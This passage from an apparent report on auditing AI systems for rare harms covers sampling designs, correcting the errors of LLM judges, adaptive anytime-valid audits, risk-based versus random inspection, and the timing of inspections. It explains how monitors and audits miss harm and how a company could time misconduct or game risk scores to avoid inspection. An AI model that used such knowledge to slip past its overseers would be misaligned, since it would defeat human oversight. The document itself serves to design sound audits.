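A company can easily make its detection look better than it is by counting only the harm it found. Facebook (2021) reported that, of the hate speech it removed, its own systems had found over 97% before any user complained. It also conceded that this rate "doesn’t tell us what we are missing", since the calculation leaves out hate speech that nobody found. Anthropic's two-stage scan of its transcripts has the same limitation. If each stage catches 90% of the problems it sees, the two together catch only 81%, and an auditor can check the first stage's rate only by sampling transcripts it did not flag.

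The screen can make an audit worse at setting a limit on total harm. If a simple random sample of 4,000 records contains no harm, the upper limit for the whole million is 750 harmful records, about half of what the split sample allows for the unflagged group alone. The split sample does worse because its weights are unequal, with 2,000 records that count 5 times each and 2,000 that count 495 times each. A standard measure called Kish's effective sample size divides the square of the sum of the weights by the sum of their squares. Here it is about 2,040, so almost half of the reading did nothing to tighten the limit on the total. But Kish's measure does not account for the extra harmful cases the auditor found, which may be what the company needs to fix the problem.

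### Weighting by severity

Dividing records into two groups is a crude use of a screen that usually produces a score. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy‑Violating Content with ML‑Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, describe how Pinterest gives every item its own chance of selection. The system has run daily for over a year, and it estimates the share of views that went to content that breaks a given policy. Each item's chance of selection is proportional to a weight:

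weight = views^ν × (risk score^γ + ε)

The exponents ν and γ set how strongly the draw favours items that many people saw and items that Pinterest's safety models score as risky. If both are zero, every item has the same chance of being drawn. The small constant ε keeps items with very low scores from dropping out of the draw. New items without a score receive the day's median score, so they can be drawn too.

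Pinterest then divides each sampled item's views by its selection probability. It adds up the results for the violating items and divides by the total for all sampled items. A poor risk score makes this estimate less precise but doesn't bias it. When the safety models change, staff check for bias by drawing samples with both the old and new scores and comparing the estimates.

In three policy areas, these samples contained 6 to 11 times as many violating items as samples weighted by views alone. Dobi and colleagues keep the actual prevalence figures confidential, but their published simulation uses a prevalence of 0.5%, which is 50 times higher than 1 in 10,000. In one area, Pinterest can detect a 5% change between two weeks with 10,000 labels a day. By a rough calculation, that takes about 800 violating items in each day's sample. At a prevalence of 1 in 10,000, a daily sample of that size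 would contain only about ten violating items, even with a tenfold gain.

An AI auditor could use severity in place of views. The auditor has to judge severity before reading the record, so severity here means how bad the harm would be if there were any. An agent that can delete files or spend money would get a higher value than a chatbot that can only talk, as would a conversation with a child compared with the same conversation with an adult.

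For estimating total harm weighted by severity, a standard rule called Neyman allocation says how to divide the reading between groups when the harm is rare:

records to read in a group ∝ records in the group × severity × √prevalence

Suppose 50,000 of the million records are agent runs with a severity of 10, the other 950,000 are chats with a severity of 1, and prevalence is the same in both. The rule assigns about 1,380 of the 4,000 reviews to agent runs, whereas a simple random sample would include about 200. The auditor has to guess the prevalence in each group from a small pilot or an earlier audit. Even if the guess is bad, the weighted estimate is still right on average.

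If severity were equal, the same rule would assign only about 670 of the 4,000 reviews to the group the screen flagged, because most of the uncertainty about the total comes from the 990,000 records it did not flag.

The severity values are judgements that no formula can correct. If an auditor reports a total weighted by severity, readers need to see the values and preferably the unweighted count too. Otherwise a company could argue for a low value in the setting where it expects the most trouble.

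### Correcting for reviewers' and model judges' mistakes

A language model used as a judge can review far more records than people can. Dobi and colleagues report that Pinterest's automated system processes over a million items a day at about 5% of the cost of human review. A system like that could easily review 30,000 records, so the main problem becomes the model's errors in judging them.

Let r be the judge's detection rate and f its false positive rate, the probability that it calls a harmless record harmful. The share of records it labels harmful is then r × p + f × (1 − p). Solving for p gives a correction that epidemiologists call the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

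p = (share labelled harmful − f) ÷ (r − f)

Suppose the judge reads all one million records, with r at 90% and f at 0.1%. It flags 90 of the 100 harmful records and about 1,000 harmless ones, so the uncorrected count is about 1,090, roughly eleven times the true number. OpenAI compares its detection problem to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

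The correction brings 1,090 back to 100, but only if the auditor knows f very precisely. With f at 0.09%, the same count gives an estimate of about 211 harmful records, and with f at 0.11% the estimate is negative. Measuring f to within 0.01 percentage points would take around 380,000 records known to be harmless. Pinterest prefers to leave the correction out of its main figure and monitor r and f over time. That seems reasonable for common violations, but the uncorrected figure would be almost useless for a harm this rare.

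Having people read everything the judge flags works better. In the example, they would read 1,090 records, confirm 90 as harmful, and divide by the detection rate of 0.9 to get 100. This estimate is much less sensitive to error. If the judge's true detection rate were 80% and it had found only 80 cases, dividing by 0.9 would give 89, which is too low but not absurd. The detection rate is still difficult to measure. Companies usually test a judge on a gold set, meaning records that experts have labelled. If those records are cases someone already noticed, the judge will probably do better on them than on cases everybody missed.

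Human reviewers make mistakes too. Clinicians who rated ChatGPT's replies in mental health conversations for OpenAI agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time on whether a reply was desirable. Meta may have two people label the same sample and a third settle any disagreement. This catches careless mistakes, but reviewers with the same training may well make the same errors.

Reviewers can greatly affect measured prevalence. In Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026), the measured prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Instagram rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% in one quarter. Meta attributed the apparent rise to better reviewer training and changes to the review process. Because the two ranges don't overlap, a reader who trusted them would have concluded that people were seeing about 50% more of this content. However, the ranges account only for sampling error. YouTube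 says explicitly that its own published ranges don't account for the quality of its raters.

### Audits that can stop at any time

The methods so far assume that the auditor fixes the sampling plan before reading any records. In practice, auditors follow leads. Someone who sees two wrong answers about drug doses will look for more and stop after finding enough, which invalidates the usual statistical methods. *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (Zhou, Vossler and colleagues, 2026) points out that a person who keeps checking an ordinary significance test as results come in is certain to get a "significant" result eventually, even if nothing is wrong.

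They treat the audit as a series of bets against the system. The auditor first defines a failure mode, which is a group of inputs that is large enough to matter and on which the system's average score falls below a threshold. The audit then runs as follows:

1. The auditor picks a group of inputs where the system may be weak, using anything learned so far.
2. The auditor draws one input at random from that group and scores the system's response.
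3. The auditor updates a running total, which starts at 1, by multiplying it by the probability of this result if the system is failing and dividing by its probability if the system just meets the threshold.
4. If the total reaches 20, the auditor stops and reports a failure mode. Otherwise the auditor goes back to the first step.

Suppose the threshold is 85% accuracy and the auditor bets that accuracy in the chosen group is only 65%. A wrong answer multiplies the total by 0.35 ÷ 0.15, or 2.33, and a right answer by 0.65 ÷ 0.85, or 0.76. Four wrong answers in a row take the total from 1 to about 30, past the 20 needed to end the audit. If the system is in fact 85% accurate, the bets break even on average, and the chance that the total ever reaches 20 is at most 1/20, or 5%. That limit holds whichever groups the auditor picks and whenever the auditor stops, which is what "anytime-valid" means.

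To test whether a system passes, the auditor sets a budget of records in advance and starts another, separate running total once the budget is spent. This total tests the claim that the auditor's strategy has reached a failing group, and correct answers raise it. If it reaches 20, the system has passed this particular audit. Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid test can usefully pass a system before the budget runs out, because an auditor who has found nothing after 30 records might still find something on the 35th.

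A pass is evidence about the whole system only under the strong assumption that the auditor's strategy would eventually settle on a failing group if one existed. The method also assumes that the auditor can sample fairly from the chosen group, which is hard when someone has to write the test cases.

The first experiment used 448 graduate-level science questions, with simulated scores that made the system worse at chemistry. The auditor could score up to 250 answers. Auditors who adapted to earlier results found the weakness far more often than those who followed a fixed plan, and an auditor who already knew the weakness was in chemistry needed only 15 to 25 answers. Auditors with fixed plans often passed the system despite its weakness. Those passes were accurate records of what the audits found, but they would have misled anyone who took them to mean that the system had no weakness.

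The other main experiment used a real tool that extracts social information, such as a patient's housing problems, from clinical notes. The tool agreed with human annotators 88% of the time overall, but agreement ranged from 58% to 100% across categories. The adaptive auditor learned to concentrate on the weak categories without being told which they were.

These results are encouraging for finding weaknesses in a system's ordinary work, but they don't carry over directly to rare harms because every failure mode in the experiments covered at least 5% of inputs. An auditor could still use the betting idea for a rare harm by drawing records at random from the whole frame and betting that there is no harm, against the claim that the prevalence is 1 in 10,000. Each harmless record then multiplies the total by 1 ÷ 0.9999, and the total reaches 20 after 29,956 records, the same sample size as at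 the start of this section. Stopping early saves a lot of reading when harm is common, but it can't reduce the number of records needed to show that harm is rare.

### Published prevalence figures

Few companies publish how often harmful content gets through. *Operationalizing content moderation “accuracy” in the Digital Services Act* (2023) lists only Facebook, YouTube and Snap as doing so. OpenAI's figures from October 2025 are the nearest equivalent for a chatbot.

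| Measure | Period | Published estimate |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI: possible signs of psychosis or mania | October 2025 | 0.07% of weekly users; 0.01% of messages |
| OpenAI: signs of suicidal planning, intent or thoughts | October 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.05% of messages |
| OpenAI: signs of emotional reliance on ChatGPT | October 2025 | 0.15% of weekly users; 0.03% of messages |
| Meta: nudity and sexual activity on Facebook | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.07–0.08% of views |
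| Meta: violent and graphic content on Facebook | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.20–0.21% of views |
| Meta: violent and graphic content on Instagram | Second quarter of 2026 | 0.14–0.15% of views |
| YouTube: all violations except spam | Fourth quarter of 2020 | 0.16–0.18% of views |

OpenAI gave no sample size, sampling method or margin of error. It called the figures initial estimates that may change materially as its definitions and methods improve, and it noted that the categories overlap. An outsider can't tell whether the true rate behind the 0.01% figure is 0.005% or 0.05%.

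The measured rate also depends on whether an audit counts users or messages. The share of users with possible signs of psychosis or mania is seven times the share of messages, presumably because one such message in a week is enough to count a user. The two suicide figures are not directly comparable, because the figure for users covers only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts.

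These figures describe the users' state but not how ChatGPT responded, which is their largest gap. OpenAI estimated that an update had cut undesirable replies in these areas by 65% to 80%, but it did not publish how common such replies were before or after. It did publish scores of 91% to 97% on test conversations, but it had chosen these for their difficulty and said they do not represent ordinary traffic. An auditor would have to draw a new sample to measure how common harmful replies are.

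Meta explains its method more fully. It samples views rather than posts, because one post may reach a million people and another nobody. Reviewers label each sampled item, and Meta publishes a 95% range. With simple random sampling, a range as narrow as 0.07–0.08% could take around a million reviews, and Meta says it stratifies partly to reduce this uncertainty. The sampled parts of Facebook and Instagram account for more than 90% of views, but they exclude private conversations on Messenger and Instagram Direct. Chatbot conversations resemble those private messages more than public posts, so an AI auditor who copied Meta's method would still have to work out how to sample private conversations, which is the hardest part.

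According to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026), the prevalence of nudity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% in late 2025 because the company used language models to close gaps in enforcement. This may be right, but Meta had announced in March that its next reports would also use AI tools to measure prevalence, so part of the fall could come from the change in measurement. An auditor could check by labeling the same sample with both the old and new methods.

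The YouTube figure, called the Violative View Rate, comes from YouTube (2021), and Firstpost's *YouTube discloses new 'Violative View Rate' metric* (2021) dates it to the last quarter of 2020. YouTube sends a sample of viewed videos to its reviewers, leaving out spam and any livestreams that don't later become ordinary videos. The rate depends on the company's rules as well as on what people watch. YouTube noted that the rate rose slightly after the company tightened its online gambling policy in early 2025.

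The NZ Herald pointed out when the rate first appeared that YouTube itself decides what counts as a violation, and that nobody independent had audited the data. If YouTube became more lenient, the rate could fall even if people watched the same videos. An outside auditor could test for this with fairly little effort by relabelling a random part of YouTube's sample, including videos YouTube judged harmless, under a fixed set of rules.

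## Choosing by risk or at random

An auditor often has to choose which customers, research teams, products or contractors to check before choosing which records to sample. Suppose an AI company has 200 business customers that run its model in private clouds. If checking one customer takes two weeks, the auditor can check about 20 a year. The auditor can pick customers where harm seems more likely, based on a score, a complaint or judgement (targeted selection), or draw customers with known probabilities (random selection).

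Targeted selection finds more problems per visit. Suppose 10 of the 200 customers have switched off a safety filter they need, and 8 of those 10 are among the 40 customers with the highest risk scores. Twenty visits within that group of 40 should find about four of them, whereas 20 visits drawn from the full list should find one. An auditor who ignores a good risk score to get a better estimate would therefore leave about three more problems unfixed. Targeting also subjects fewer careful customers to inspection.

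But an auditor who never looks outside the top 40 will never find the other two customers, and cannot tell whether there are two or fifty. Random selection gives every customer a chance of a visit, so the auditor can estimate how many there are and may find a kind of problem that nobody had thought to score. It also means that no customer can count on being left alone. Under a risk score, most customers are fairly safe from inspection, and those who learn how the score works can improve theirs without reducing any harm.

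### Evidence from workplace safety inspections

Workplace safety has unusually good evidence because US regulators have chosen some inspections by lottery. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, compared 409 randomly inspected workplaces in California with 409 similar ones. Injuries fell by about 9.5% after an inspection, and the cost of injury claims fell by 26%. A U.S. Department of Labor review rates this evidence as moderate. The researchers did not know which workplaces had been in the lottery but not selected, so they had to construct the comparison group themselves.

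In *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting*, Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2023) later studied a national programme in which they could also see the workplaces that were not selected for inspection. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) ranked workplaces in hazardous industries by their reported injury rates and put those with the highest rates on a list. If a local office could not visit every workplace on its list, it entered the number of inspections it could manage, and software drew that many workplaces at random. The researchers estimate that each inspection led to 2.4 fewer serious injuries over five years, a fall of 9%.

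Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections*, a summary by the study's funder, gives a smaller figure. In the analysis the researchers specified in advance, being randomly selected for inspection reduced serious injuries by 3%, or by 4% at the workplaces that inspectors actually visited. The result narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). About a quarter of the workplaces that weren't selected were inspected within the next three years anyway. This analysis did not adjust for those inspections, which probably partly explains why the figure is smaller. Inspections seem to have helped, but it's hard to be confident about how much.

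Johnson and colleagues also estimated how many injuries OSHA could have prevented by choosing the same number of workplaces differently. Conversable Economist's *Improving Regulatory Targeting* (2024) quotes the results:

| How OSHA could have chosen workplaces | Injuries prevented, compared with the actual programme |
|---|---|
| Most injuries over several past years | 1.9 times as many |
| Most injuries predicted by machine learning | 2.1 times as many |
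| Largest predicted benefit from an inspection | 2.2 times as many |

The simple rule in the first row achieves most of the gain. The list OSHA actually used relied on a single year of injury data, which was about two years old by the time of inspection. As Conversable Economist points out, a workplace with one bad year may already have fixed the problem. An AI auditor who ranks customers by several years of incidents might do nearly as well as one with a complicated model, and could explain the ranking to the customers. However, OSHA never tried any of these rules, so the figures are estimates from past data. The lottery made these estimates much easier to produce, because similar workplaces could be compared with and without an inspection.

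Scores that use self-reported data can also reward poor reporting. A researcher writing for the Center for Progressive Reform argues that targeting by injury rate sends OSHA to many firms that follow the rules and misses firms that under-report injuries or whose hazards have not hurt anyone badly yet. Johnson and colleagues explain that OSHA partly dealt with this by adding some workplaces each year that had ignored its survey or reported very low injury rates, to check their data. An AI auditor could do the same with customers who have never reported an incident.

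Johnson, Levine and Toffel (2017), in *Organizational and Geographic Spillover Effects of Regulatory Inspections*, found no statistically significant effect of an OSHA inspection on nearby or similar workplaces. An auditor therefore shouldn't assume that inspecting one customer will improve the others. Random inspections might still make everyone more careful, as people who favour them often hope, because a firm may take more care if it knows it could be inspected, whether or not its neighbour has been.

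### What random tax audits are for

Most US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits target returns that look wrong. The IRS also audits about 15,000 randomly selected returns a year, almost line by line, to estimate how much tax goes unpaid nationwide. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that the IRS trains one of its main risk scores only on the random audits. Targeted audits cover only returns that somebody already suspected, so on their own they reveal little about the errors the score misses.

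Henderson and colleagues tested whether one programme could do both jobs. They used the random audits from 2006 to 2014 to simulate an agency that could check only 600 of more than 10,000 returns a year. The table shows how much unpaid tax the agency found under each rule and how well it could estimate the average amount owed per return. Bias is the average difference between the estimates and the true figure, and spread is their standard deviation across runs.

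| How the agency chooses 600 returns | Unpaid tax found | Bias | Spread | Audits that found less than $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All at random | $12.7 million | 1.5% | 14.7% | 53% |
| Highest predicted amounts | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8% | 37% |
| About 10% at random, the rest by prediction; estimate from a model | $41.3 million | 6.1% | 7.5% | 38% |
| The same returns; estimate from the random ones only | $41.3 million | 4.3% | 37.4% | 38% |
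| Every return has some chance, and riskier ones have more | $40.5 million | 0.6% | 24.5% | 38% |

Purely random selection found less than a third as much tax as the other rules, and over half of its audits turned up almost nothing. Purely targeted selection found the most tax but gave a badly biased estimate. Choosing about 10% of audits at random cut that bias by more than half and found about 5% less tax, a difference within the margin of error.

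The last rule in the table, which Henderson and colleagues call Adaptive Bin Sampling, groups returns by predicted risk and draws more often from the riskier groups. Every return has a known chance of selection, so the agency can remove the bias by weighting each result by the inverse of that chance. Henderson and colleagues prefer this approach because they consider biased estimates unacceptable for many public purposes. Going by the table, though, the model's biased estimate in the third row would usually have been closer to the truth, since its spread was less than a third as large. But an agency using the model would have no direct way to see its bias because, unlike the researchers, it wouldn't know the true figure.

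Even the purely targeted rule relied on random audits at first. Results took a year to arrive, so the simulated agency chose at random every return it audited in the first two years and trained its model on them. An auditor who makes only targeted visits from the start, using a score built on old complaints, would probably get worse results than those in the second row.

Random audits can also reveal that a score selects for the wrong thing. In *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024) infer race from names and neighbourhoods and estimate that the IRS audits Black taxpayers at 2.9 to 4.7 times the rate of other taxpayers, although the IRS does not know anyone's race. Much of the disparity arises among people who claim the Earned Income Tax Credit, a benefit for low earners.

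To find out why, Elzayn and colleagues used nearly 72,000 random audits to simulate other ways of selecting these claimants. The main IRS programme for auditing them targets overclaimed credits. If it targeted the largest total of unpaid tax instead, it would audit Black claimants at lower rates than others, because the people who owe most tend to under-report business income and are disproportionately not Black. The IRS would also find more unpaid tax, although each audit would cost more.

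AI auditors face a similar choice when they build a score. If they rank customers by the number of conversations that a screen flags, they will probably rank customers whose users write in English higher, because many screens work best in English. The score would then measure how easy harm is to detect rather than how much there is.

### When targeting confirms itself

A score can also go wrong when auditors update it with the results of their own inspections. Suppose two settings have equal traffic and 1% of the records in each are harmful, but the auditor arbitrarily starts with 900 reviews in the first setting and 100 in the second. If reviewers recognise every harmful record, they should find about nine in the first and one in the second. The auditor then splits next year's 1,000 reviews in proportion to the finds, so the first setting gets 900 again. Nine finds against one look like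 good evidence for the split, so the auditor can repeat the mistake every year.

Dividing the finds by the number of reviews corrects this, because 9 in 900 and 1 in 100 are both 1%. But the corrected rate is unreliable with only 100 reviews, which have a 37% chance of finding nothing when the prevalence is 1%. An auditor who accepted 0% as the true rate would stop reviewing the second setting and never discover the mistake.

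If the second setting has twice the harm, splitting reviews by finds rightly shifts them toward that setting, but keeps doing so even after its share of reviews matches its share of the harm. The second setting's 100 reviews grow to about 182 in the next year, 308 the year after and 471 the year after that. After ten years, the first setting would get only about nine of the 1,000 reviews, even though it still has a third of the harm.

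Researchers have studied this problem most closely in predictive policing, where software uses past crime records to suggest where officers should patrol. Kristian Lum and William Isaac (2016) studied drug crime in Oakland, California. According to the American Mathematical Society's account, they estimated that drug use was about equally common across the city, but some neighbourhoods had about 200 times more drug arrests than the areas outside them. When Lum and Isaac fed the police records into the company PredPol's published algorithm, it repeatedly sent simulated patrols to the same neighbourhoods. Adding the new arrests there to the data moved the predictions further from the true rates.

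PredPol replied, according to Mic's *(Exclusive) Crime-prediction tool PredPol amplifies racially biased policing, study shows*, that it avoids predicting drug crime because police can enforce drug laws selectively. The Markup (2021) adds that Lum and Isaac did not use predictions from a real deployment. A later study by PredPol's founders found that people of colour in Los Angeles were arrested at about the same rate whether software or human analysts chose the locations. The evidence from real policing is therefore weaker than the simulations suggest, though a feedback loop is still possible because the human analysts may have relied on the same records.

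In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) imagine an urn with one ball for each recorded crime in two areas, and a different colour for each area. Each day the police draw a ball to decide where to patrol, then put it back. If they find a crime, they add another ball of the same colour. When both areas have the same crime rate, the long-run split of patrols depends only on luck and the starting balls. If one area starts with nine balls and the other with one, their formula gives the first area a 1 in 512 chance of ending up with less than half the patrols. If the crime rates are 10% and 11%, the area with the higher rate eventually gets all the patrols.

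Reports from residents weaken the loop because they can come from places police don't visit, but Ensign and colleagues prove that these reports don't remove it. Suppose two areas have crime rates of 1% and 3%, and reports count as much as crimes police discover. The first area then has 25% of the crime but gets only about 18% of the patrols. This example also assumes that residents of both areas report crime equally well. With AI, people may not know that a model was involved in harm they suffered, so complaints could be a weaker corrective.

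### Mixing risk and chance

The simplest mixed rule reserves some visits for random selection. The auditor with 20 visits might choose five at random from all 200 customers, including those with high scores, because otherwise the five visits would describe only the customers who seemed safe. The auditor can also compare the random visits with the 15 targeted ones to see whether the score predicts problems, although this will take a few years of visits.

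A minimum inspection probability gives every customer some chance of a visit each year. If the minimum is 5%, no single find counts as more than 20 customers in the weighted estimate. For 200 customers, that minimum takes ten visits, or half the budget. A customer with the minimum chance still has about a 60% probability of going ten years without a visit.

Rotation closes that gap by ensuring that everyone is eventually visited. With 20 visits a year, however, a full rotation of 200 customers would take ten years and leave no visits for anything else. Customers would also know they were safe from another visit for a while after each one, unless the auditor also made some random visits. Rotation therefore suits short lists, such as a company's dozen research teams.

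Auditors should also reserve a few visits for following up complaints. A complaint can point to a serious problem that doesn't affect the risk score, and auditors shouldn't wait for a random draw to reach it. But people complain only about harm they notice, and confident or well-connected customers probably complain more. Auditors should therefore exclude these visits from any estimate of how common a problem is, unless they can work out the chance that each customer would have been selected anyway.

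### A proposal for auditing AI research

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) proposes a mixture of this kind for AI companies' own research. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and Bodkin and colleagues worry that staff approve work they do not understand. In a comprehension audit, an independent auditor picks a piece of research, such as a change to a training method, and questions the people responsible, who must answer without using AI. If they can't explain an important part, the company must pause any release that depends on the work until they can.

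The auditors would have a limited number of audits and wide discretion over how to use them. They could pick work because it is important or new, because they have not looked at a team for a while, or because something suggests that nobody has read it carefully. A low rate of human code review is one such sign. In a study of open-source AI projects, Bodkin and colleagues found that people reviewed about 80% of changes with no trace of AI use, but fewer than 30% of those from accounts that submit changes in bulk. They treat such figures only as a reason to look more closely, since a team could review everything and still not understand it.

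Some audits would be chosen at random or spread across teams by stratified sampling. Auditors can normally cancel an audit while preparing it, for example because the team clearly understands its work, and they then write a short report giving the reason. They cannot cancel audits selected at random or for coverage. This safeguard is important because dropping the teams that looked competent would inflate the measured failure rate. Bodkin and colleagues also want companies to report the results of risk-based audits separately from those of audits chosen for coverage.

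Their detection table gives the number of random audits needed for a certain chance of finding at least one failure:

| Share of work that would fail | 50% chance | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 14 audits | 45 audits | 90 audits |
| 10% | 7 audits | 22 audits | 44 audits |
| 25% | 3 audits | 9 audits | 17 audits |

The calculation is the same as for rare harmful records. At a failure rate of 10%, the chance of finding no failures in 22 audits is 0.9^22, or about 10%. At a failure rate of 1%, a 90% chance of finding at least one failure requires 230 audits, far more than the proposal's budget. Bodkin and colleagues accept that auditors must rely more on risk signals when failures are uncommon.

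The table assumes that failures are independent, which is unlikely within one team, and that auditors recognise every failure they inspect. If they recognise only 80%, 28 audits are needed instead of 22. The table applies only to random audits. If half of a budget of 22 goes to targeted audits, the 11 random ones have about a 69% chance of catching at least one failure when the failure rate is 10%, though the targeted audits may well catch one first.

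Finding one failure would justify a closer look, but the company still wouldn't know whether 5% or 30% of its research had the same problem. If 17 random audits found no failures, the true rate could still be as high as 16% at 95% confidence.

Bodkin and colleagues suggest a pilot of 22 audits, which no company has tried yet. They expect it to take two auditors about three months and the company's staff around 150 hours, not counting the time needed to set up access.

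### Setting the random share

The size of the random sample should depend first on what the auditor wants to conclude, and it makes more sense to set it as a number of records than as a percentage of the budget. For example, ruling out a prevalence of 1% or more at 95% confidence takes about 300 random records with no problems found. That is 7.5% of a budget of 4,000 reviews but 30% of a budget of 1,000. In Henderson and colleagues' simulation, 10% of the budget was only about 60 random returns a year, which is why the estimate from those returns alone varied so widely.

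This favours targeting when each inspection is expensive. If the auditor drew all 20 customer visits at random and found nothing wrong, up to 26 of the 200 customers could still have their filters off. That conclusion is too weak to justify giving up most of the targeted visits if the score is any good. Reading records is cheaper, and wrongly suspecting a record doesn't make a customer spend a week answering an inspector's questions. An auditor could therefore reasonably choose most customers by risk and draw many of each customer's records at random.

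The random share should also be larger when there is less reason to trust the score. A new product has no history to build a score from, so its first audit should be mostly random, as should the first audit after a major change of model. If random visits then find problems much less often than targeted ones, the auditor can move some of the budget towards targeting. If they find problems about as often, the score isn't helping and the auditor should replace it.

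Even when a risk score has a long record of success, auditors should make some random visits, because the score's failures will be in places it rates as low-risk, which they would not otherwise visit. They should fix the number of random visits before the year's results come in. If they don't, these visits will be the first to be cut when a few serious complaints arrive and the budget runs short. The company should have no say in which customers or teams are randomly selected.

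## When to inspect, and whether to give notice

New York City, the European Union and Illinois each require a yearly audit, while the White House accord sets no interval. But a company can replace its model several times a year, and staff who know roughly when an auditor will come can prepare. An auditor therefore must decide how often to inspect and how much to tell the company beforehand.

### How often to inspect each part of a company

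*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) compares four schedules for internal auditors, who work for the company but report to its board. Across industries, auditors usually return to high-risk areas every year, moderate-risk areas every one to two years and low-risk areas every two to three. Gomez and colleagues doubt that this is enough for AI companies, where major models come out roughly every 110 days, so an annual audit would have to cover about three models.

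How often to inspect depends mainly on how quickly the findings go out of date, which varies within the same company:

| What the auditor inspects | Suggested rhythm | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Board oversight, who may approve a release, stable infrastructure | Once a year | These change slowly, so findings last |
| Model behaviour, safety filters and other fast-changing safeguards, where the risk is highest | Every three or six months | New models and new ways around the filters soon make findings obsolete |
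| Logging, access controls and monitoring | Continuously, by software | Software can collect the evidence automatically |
| Anything affected by an unexpected event | A one-off review lasting six to eight weeks | The next scheduled audit may come too late |

Quarterly audits are rare even in high-risk industries. A formal audit can take several weeks of preparation, fieldwork and reporting, and at an AI company the staff who answer the auditor's questions are often the ones responsible for safety. Full audits every three months could well leave them less time to fix what the last audit found.

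Continuous auditing puts less strain on staff. For example, software could check every hour that each server is still sending its logs and that only approved people can reach an unreleased model. But this software is expensive to build, and Gomez and colleagues point out that somebody has to audit it too.

Someone also has to check that records are still being collected. In *What's Missing in Environmental (Self-)Monitoring*, Mu, Rubin and Zou tested whether US air pollution monitors tended to shut down on days when local governments had forecast bad air. One monitor in Jersey City, New Jersey, collected 33% fewer samples on those days. Among more than 1,300 monitors, they found clusters with similar patterns in 14 metropolitan areas. An auditor who relies on a company's automatic logs should therefore check when gaps occur as well as how many there are.

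### Events that should trigger a new audit

Risks can change before the next scheduled audit. In August 2025 Anthropic reported that people were still closely directing the cyberattacks that used its model. Three months later it disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI had done most of the work. Auditors following a plan approved that summer could have been focusing on the wrong risks by the autumn.

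Gomez and colleagues suggest extra reviews after safety incidents, unexpected gains in a model's abilities, or releases made without the required approval.

After a model update, earlier tests and samples describe a model that people no longer use. The auditor should repeat the tests and draw new random records from the updated version, but can usually keep last year's findings about the board. Changing a product's instructions or surrounding software may matter as much as changing the model, since OpenAI's preliminary finding was that these could change the rate of attacks by a factor of more than 100.

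A new tool changes how much damage a system can do, even if the model stays the same. If a chatbot becomes able to send email, the auditor should check which accounts it can use, who can stop it and whether the logs record every message. The auditor should do this before most users get the tool.

After an incident, the auditor should look for the same cause elsewhere. The auditor should also check whether the company's fix works, which may take several visits. Gomez and colleagues recommend temporarily auditing more often for this purpose.

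One weakness of event triggers is that the company usually decides what counts as an update or an incident. An auditor can reduce this problem by getting automatic notice of every change to a model, its tools or its filters. But a trigger tied to releases would still miss models used only internally, which is partly why METR favours periodic assessments of whole companies. Event-triggered audits should therefore supplement the regular schedule.

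### Fixed dates or random ones

Suppose an auditor inspects a setting every 90 days on average. Every inspection finds any harm happening that day, and the company then stops it.

If inspections come exactly 90 days apart, harm that begins at a random time lasts up to 90 days, and 45 on average. The auditor could instead make the timing memoryless, with the same chance of an inspection every day, about 1 in 90, however recent the last one was. *Statistical Constraints* (2014), which treats inspection planning as a scheduling problem, calls this clearly desirable and tests for it by checking that the gaps between inspections roughly follow an exponential distribution. Under such a schedule, harm lasts 90 days on average, twice as long as with inspections at fixed intervals.

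This may seem wrong, since the average gap between inspections is still 90 days. But long gaps take up more of the calendar than short ones, so harm is more likely to begin during a long gap. The general formula is:

average time until harm is found = (average gap ÷ 2) × (1 + variance of the gaps ÷ average gap²)

With fixed dates, the variance is zero and the result is 45 days. With memoryless timing, the variance equals the square of the average gap, which doubles the result to 90 days.

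Suppose the harm lasts only 30 days and then stops by itself. A fixed schedule catches it with probability 30 ÷ 90, or 33%, if the harm's timing is unrelated to the inspections, but with probability zero if someone starts it the day after an inspection. Memoryless timing catches it with probability 1 − e^(−30/90), or 28%, whenever it starts.

The table adds two compromises with the same average number of inspections. In one, the auditor picks a random day in each 90-day quarter. In the other, half the inspections are at fixed intervals of 180 days and the other half are memoryless.

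| Schedule | Average time until lasting harm is found | Chance of catching a 30-day episode at an arbitrary time | Chance if someone times the episode to avoid inspection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, every 90 days | 45 days | 33% | 0% |
| Random day in each quarter | 52.5 days | 33% | 0% |
| Half fixed, half memoryless | 66 days | 29% | 15% |
| Memoryless | 90 days | 28% | 28% |

If an inspector visits on one random day each quarter, the company knows after the visit that nobody will come back before the quarter ends. If the visit falls in the first 60 days, someone can fit in a 30-day episode without risk of inspection. Any rule that guarantees exactly one visit per period has this flaw.

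The choice between fixed dates and memoryless timing depends on what the auditor is looking for. Fixed dates are better for unintended faults that last until someone notices them, such as a safety filter left off by mistake. They also limit such a fault to 90 days, whereas memoryless timing leaves a 14% chance that it lasts more than 180. Memoryless timing is better for conduct that people can start and stop, such as skipping human review when a deadline is close. An auditor who expects both could reasonably use the mixed schedule.

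Real inspections also miss things. If each one has a 50% chance of finding the harm, the average time to find it rises to 135 days with fixed dates and 180 with memoryless timing. Fixed dates then have a smaller proportional advantage, and improving the inspections would help more than changing their timing.

### How people respond to predictable inspections

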